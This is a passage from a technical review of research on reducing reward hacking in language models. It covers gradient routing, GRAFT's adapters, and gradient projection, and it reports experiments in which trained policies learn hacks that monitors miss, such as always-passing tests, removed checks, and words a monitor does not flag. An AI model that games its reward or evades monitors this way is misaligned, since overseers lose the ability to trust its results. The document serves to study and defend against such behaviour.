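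With 5% of squares under oversight, this policy performed about as well as the alternatives did with six times as much oversight. One alternative penalised the policy for reaching a ghost under oversight and rewarded it for reaching anything else. That policy learned to avoid ghosts under oversight and go to nearby ghosts that nobody was checking. The second alternative trained only on episodes whose outcome was known, and it failed to learn the task properly when oversight was below 40%.

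Other researchers later reran the test and found that the penalised policy did well at first, then got worse as it learned to exploit the gaps in oversight. They set aside some of the supervised episodes and kept the version of the policy that scored best on them, a standard technique called early stopping. This roughly matched gradient routing, though it did slightly worse at 1% oversight. The original comparison therefore overstated the advantage of routing. Early stopping requires held-out episodes that resemble those the policy will face later, which are easy to get when the board is random but may be hard to get elsewhere.

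### GRAFT, step by step

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, adapted the method to language models and to monitors with systematic blind spots. Their version, GRAFT, starts from a trained model and freezes it. They add two adapters, which are small sets of new neurons beside the existing ones in every layer. The retain adapter stays in the final model, and the forget adapter does not. Both have no effect at the start of training. Each training step then works as follows:

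1. The policy answers prompts from the target environment, whose reward it can hack, with both adapters switched on.
2. It answers prompts from a separate anchor environment with only the retain adapter switched on. Ideally, this environment has no loopholes.
3. The monitor flags the hacks it recognises among the target answers.
4. The program computes each target answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward of the unflagged answers to the same prompt, divided by the standard deviation of all the rewards for that prompt. Anchor answers get the ordinary GRPO advantage.
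5. Unflagged target answers update both adapters. Flagged answers update only the forget adapter, with double weight. Anchor answers update only the retain adapter.

After the last step, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

The changed baseline in step 4 matters because flagged hacks usually earn high rewards and would raise the average. In the earlier example comparing penalties with screening, the correct answer and the flagged hack each earn 3, and the two wrong answers earn 0. With GRPO's usual baseline, the three answers that update the retain adapter would have advantages of +1.5, −1.5 and −1.5. These sum to −1.5, so training would on balance make the retain adapter's answers less likely. Ward and colleagues found that this made the final policy less stable. Leaving the hack out of the baseline lowers the average to 1 and gives the updates in the table, before division by the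 standard deviation.

| Answer | Retain adapter | Forget adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +2 | +2 |
| Hack, flagged | No update | +4 |
| Wrong (each) | −1 | −1 |

The double weight gives the flagged hack the same total push as the correct answer, 4. Without it, the policy would learn flagged hacks more slowly than unflagged ones, so the monitor would act as a weak penalty. Ward and colleagues also had to change the optimiser, because Adam, the usual choice, divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of its gradient's size, which would cancel much of the masking and doubling. GRAFT computes that estimate as if no routing had taken place.

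Anchor updates are included because the policy produces all its target answers with both adapters on. Without these updates, training would never directly improve the policy that the developer will use. For a similar reason, Shilov and colleagues had already trained on some text with the dedicated parameters switched off.

### A hack that the monitor could not see

Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT by training Qwen3-8B on a game called Countdown. The model must combine given integers into an expression that equals a target, using each integer once. It returns two pieces of code, a solution and a test, and earns full reward if the solution passes the test. It can cheat by writing a test that always passes, by removing the check that each integer was used once, or by changing the problem to an easier one. The monitor caught every always-passing test but neither of the other two hacks.

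Before reinforcement learning, Ward and colleagues trained the model on examples that made it hack 4.7% of the time, so that it would find the loopholes more reliably. The anchor environment was a set of ordinary programming problems. The table gives hack rates on prompts where hacking was possible, averaged over eight random seeds for GRAFT and three for the other training methods.

| Training | Hack rate |
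|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 4.7% |
| Penalty on flagged answers | About 26%, by removing the check |
| Both adapters updated on every answer, one then deleted | About 22% |
| GRAFT, before deletion | Up to 38%, by always-passing tests |
| GRAFT, after deletion | 1.6% (standard error 0.4) |

With the penalty, the policy stopped using tests that always pass and learned to remove the check. A developer who could see only flagged hacks would have chosen this policy over the other baselines. Ward and colleagues simulated that choice, and the selected policy hacked in 28% of its answers.

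After deletion, the GRAFT policy's solve rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's in a version of the game without loopholes. Updating both adapters on every answer and then deleting one gave a similar gain, so routing explains the low hack rate but not the improvement on the task.

The undetected hacks never became common during GRAFT training, so deleting the forget adapter only had to remove always-passing tests, the kind of hack the monitor could detect. The experiment shows that GRAFT can keep a policy from learning undetected hacks, but it provides little evidence about whether deletion would remove them once learned.

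GRAFT also had no lead over inoculation prompting when only half of the prompts allowed hacking. Inoculation prompting means instructing the model to hack during training and leaving the instruction out afterwards, so the model has less need to learn hacking as a default.

### Six toy environments

Ward and colleagues also trained a much smaller model, SmolLM2-135M, in six simple environments. In one, it answers questions such as "What color is a banana?" A correct answer earns a reward of 1, and each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite" earns an extra 0.1 on questions about colour. The monitor flags every word except "indeed". Without a monitor, the policy learned to use both "indeed" and "actually". With a penalty, it consistently used "indeed".

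Ward and colleagues found the same pattern across the six environments, with three seeds each. Penalising or dropping flagged answers almost eliminated detectable hacks but left high rates of undetectable ones. GRAFT gave the lowest hack rate of the methods tested and improved on the starting model at the intended task. Before deletion, its policy hacked but had not learned to prefer the forms that the monitor missed. Some of these policies produced undetectable hacks throughout training, so deletion, unlike in Countdown, removed hacks that the monitor had never flagged.

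Ward and colleagues then made the monitor overlook detectable hacks at random. Even when the monitor caught only a tenth of them, GRAFT often reduced hacking considerably. At every detection rate, models trained with GRAFT hacked less than models trained with the penalty, though they often did worse at the task.

These environments favour GRAFT in one respect, because Ward and colleagues chose them so that an unmonitored policy would mostly learn detectable hacks and a penalty would fail. When they swapped which hacks the monitor could and could not detect in an addition task, the GRAFT policy hacked about 60% of the time. The swap made little difference in two other environments, where a substantial share of hacks remained detectable. The method seems to need a monitor that can detect a reasonable share of what the policy actually does.

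### A supervised test with 32 billion parameters

Routing also works with supervised training, where the model imitates recorded answers. Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on records of other models doing multi-step programming tasks. Half the records contained reward hacking, and a fifth of those were labelled. Labelled hacks updated only the forget adapter. A random 1% of the unlabelled records served as anchors, even though nearly half the unlabelled records contained hacks.

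Ward and colleagues then gave each model 99 new tasks and a prompt that told it to cheat. The GRAFT model never cheated, while the untrained model and a model trained on perfectly filtered records each cheated on about 30% of tasks. When the researchers updated both adapters on all the data and then deleted one, the model cheated on about 80%. The GRAFT model also solved as many tasks honestly as the model trained on perfectly filtered records.

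With zero cheats in 99 tasks, the 90% confidence interval for the cheating rate extends to about 2.7%. This interval accounts for the choice of tasks but not for variation between training runs, and there was only one run per method. Without the prompt, most methods cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks, too few to rank them. The labeled hacks were a random sample of all the hacks, so this experiment didn't test a monitor that consistently misses certain kinds. Ward and colleagues also point out that when a user asks the model to cheat, refusing isn't always desirable.

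### Why this differs from dropping flagged answers

In the example with four answers, the retain adapter gets exactly the updates it would get if training dropped the flagged hack. Yet in the toy environments, dropping flagged answers led to undetected hacking, and GRAFT did not. The difference must come from the forget adapter, which is on while the policy writes its target answers and while the program computes their gradients. Ward and colleagues suggest three ways the forget adapter could protect the retain adapter.

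**Fewer undetected hacks.** A policy that already earns full reward from always-passing tests gains nothing by switching to another hack, so the other hacks stay rare. A penalty removes that reward and makes switching worthwhile. This fits the Countdown results, but it can't explain the supervised test, where the training data were fixed, or the toy environments where undetected hacks appeared throughout.

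**Smaller updates.** Training the forget adapter on detected hacks may also make undetected hacks more likely, which can shrink the updates they make to the retain adapter. Suppose the policy hacks with probability P, the logistic function of r + f, where r comes from the retain adapter and f from the forget adapter. The gradient of a hack's log-probability with respect to r is then 1 − P. If f raises P from 0.5 to 0.9, this gradient falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The policy also samples hacks more often, but the average gradient from hacks per sample still falls, from 0.25 to 0.09. In reinforcement learning, the average can instead rise when hacks start out rare. For example, raising P from 0.05 to 0.5 increases it about fivefold.

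Through absorption, the retain adapter gets a smaller share of each update. Suppose a neuron for cheating in the forget adapter has an activation of 1 and a similar neuron in the retain adapter has an activation of 0.1. In ordinary gradient descent, a weight's update is proportional to the activation that feeds it, so the forget adapter's weight changes ten times as much. That change is then multiplied by an activation ten times as large, so its effect on the output grows a hundred times as much.

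The evidence for these last two mechanisms is weak. In the supervised test, GRAFT did better than a method that trains the forget adapter first, freezes it and then trains the retain adapter, which suggests that smaller updates from a fixed adapter are not the whole explanation. For absorption, Shilov and colleagues found that unlabelled Spanish text mainly changed the parameters set aside for Spanish. But the other parameters received updates of similar size from both languages, and Ward and colleagues did not see a strong separation between the two adapters in exploratory toy experiments.

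### What influence the policy keeps

GRAFT removes the monitor from the reward, but the policy's answers still determine which of them the monitor flags. Let u be the share of target answers that the monitor does not flag and ρ their average reward. With a large group of answers, and before division by the standard deviation, the retain adapter's average update on the target environment is

∇(uρ) − ρ∇u = u∇ρ,

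where the second term on the left comes from the changed baseline. The result contains no ∇u, so the retain adapter gets no credit for making flags rarer. But ρ includes the rewards of hacks that the monitor missed. The retain adapter is still under pressure to make those hacks a larger share of the unflagged answers, and only the forget adapter's presence weakens that pressure.

The policy could also affect which of its behaviours survive when the forget adapter is deleted. If it solved hard problems only in answers that also contained a flagged hack, the forget adapter would learn the skill, and deleting the adapter would remove it. If it kept some unwanted behaviour out of flagged answers, the retain adapter could learn that behaviour. Training doesn't directly encourage either pattern, because an answer earns the same reward whether or not the monitor flags it. A policy that already had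 a reason to protect a behaviour might still act this way, but none of these experiments tested for that.

Two parts of the experiments do put some pressure on the policy to avoid flags. In the toy environments, the anchor environment was the target environment with a penalty on flagged answers, and the penalty applied to a fifth of each batch. In the Countdown experiment, Ward and colleagues tuned the learning rate for high reward and few flags, because a real developer could see only those two measures. Choosing between runs this way could favour one whose hacks go undetected.

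### Where GRAFT fails

GRAFT often does worse at the intended task than a penalty does. Unflagged correct answers update both adapters, so deleting the forget adapter may remove part of the skill. Ward and colleagues saw signs of this when they moved the Countdown policy to other programming tasks. In four of five prompt variations, deleting the adapter lowered task performance by 3 to 7 points, although there was almost no extra hacking to remove.

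The policy may also stop attempting the task. In one version of a sorting environment, the policy couldn't distinguish prompts that allowed hacking from those that didn't, and it learned to hack on all of them. It then produced no correct answers for training to reinforce. A penalty did slightly better because it lowered the reward for hacking, which changed the policy's outputs. GRAFT can't do this because it doesn't change the reward.

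Finding good anchors is another difficulty, since a developer who could easily build an environment without loopholes would have less need for GRAFT. Anchors weren't necessary in Countdown, where the policy hacked 0.4% of the time and scored 77.8% on the task without them, compared with 1.6% and 79.2% with them. But in the toy environments, removing them brought task performance close to zero in two cases and below the starting model's in a third. Ward and colleagues suggest using easier tasks as anchors, which a developer can check for loopholes.

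*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) stresses that its experiments used small models and simple monitors. The monitors in the reinforcement-learning experiments followed fixed rules, whereas a developer would probably use a language model as a judge. A judge's misses are less predictable than those of a word list that lacks a word, and its false alarms would keep the retain adapter from training on good answers. GRAFT can also be combined with penalties, and the paper suggests that a developer with several monitors could use some for penalties and others for routing.

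### Routing without labels

GRAFT needs a monitor that recognises at least some hacks. One independent researcher tried to replace the monitor with a steering vector, a direction in the model's activations. The researcher took about 20 pairs of hacking and honest solutions, averaged the differences between their activations, and used the resulting vector to decide which answers to route.

At first this eliminated hacking in Qwen3-4B, but so did a direction computed from text about vampires and werewolves. To save time, the researcher had added ready-made hacks to the training batches, and almost any meaningful direction could separate these from the model's own answers. Without the added hacks, no steering vector identified hacks precisely enough to be useful.

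The researcher then used the hacking direction only to set the starting values of two adapters and let training sort the updates between them. With both adapters on, the policy hacked 52.9% of the time, and deleting one lowered the rate to 19.5%. With the direction reversed, the final policy still hacked only about 22% of the time, so the direction may have mattered little.

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restrict every update in the same way, whatever example it came from. They first train the model briefly on clean examples and find the K main directions, u₁ to u_K, in which this changed the output of each weight matrix. During reinforcement learning they replace the matrix's gradient G with

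(α₁u₁u₁ᵀ + … + α_K u_K u_Kᵀ) G,

where the weights α sum to one and are larger for directions that the clean training used more. The rest of the gradient is discarded.

The idea came from comparing a run with hacking to one without. Between steps 20 and 80, the main direction of change stayed fairly constant in the run without hacking, with an average similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the direction didn't change). The similarity was about 0.2 lower in the run with hacking. This doesn't show that the drift in direction causes hacking, since learning a hack after learning the task would also change the direction.

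Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on math problems with a loophole in the prompt. The table gives the true reward, measured without the loophole, at its peak and after one and two passes through the data.

| Method | Peak | One pass | Two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Sharpness-aware training | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0 |
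| Projection, K = 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection, K = 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection, K = 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

The gradient penalty, Ackermann and colleagues' method, only delayed the collapse here. Sharpness-aware training also favours flat optima. Under ordinary training, the policy learned to exploit the loophole within about 50 steps. With K = 5 or 10, this took about 200 steps, and with K = 1 it had not happened after 400.

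Deng and colleagues call the study preliminary and describe the effect as a delay. Discarding part of every gradient may slow learning in general, which could account for some of the delay. Projection requires clean examples instead of a monitor. It can block a hack that nobody has thought to look for, but only if learning the hack takes the model outside the trusted directions. A larger K leaves more room to learn both the task and the hack.
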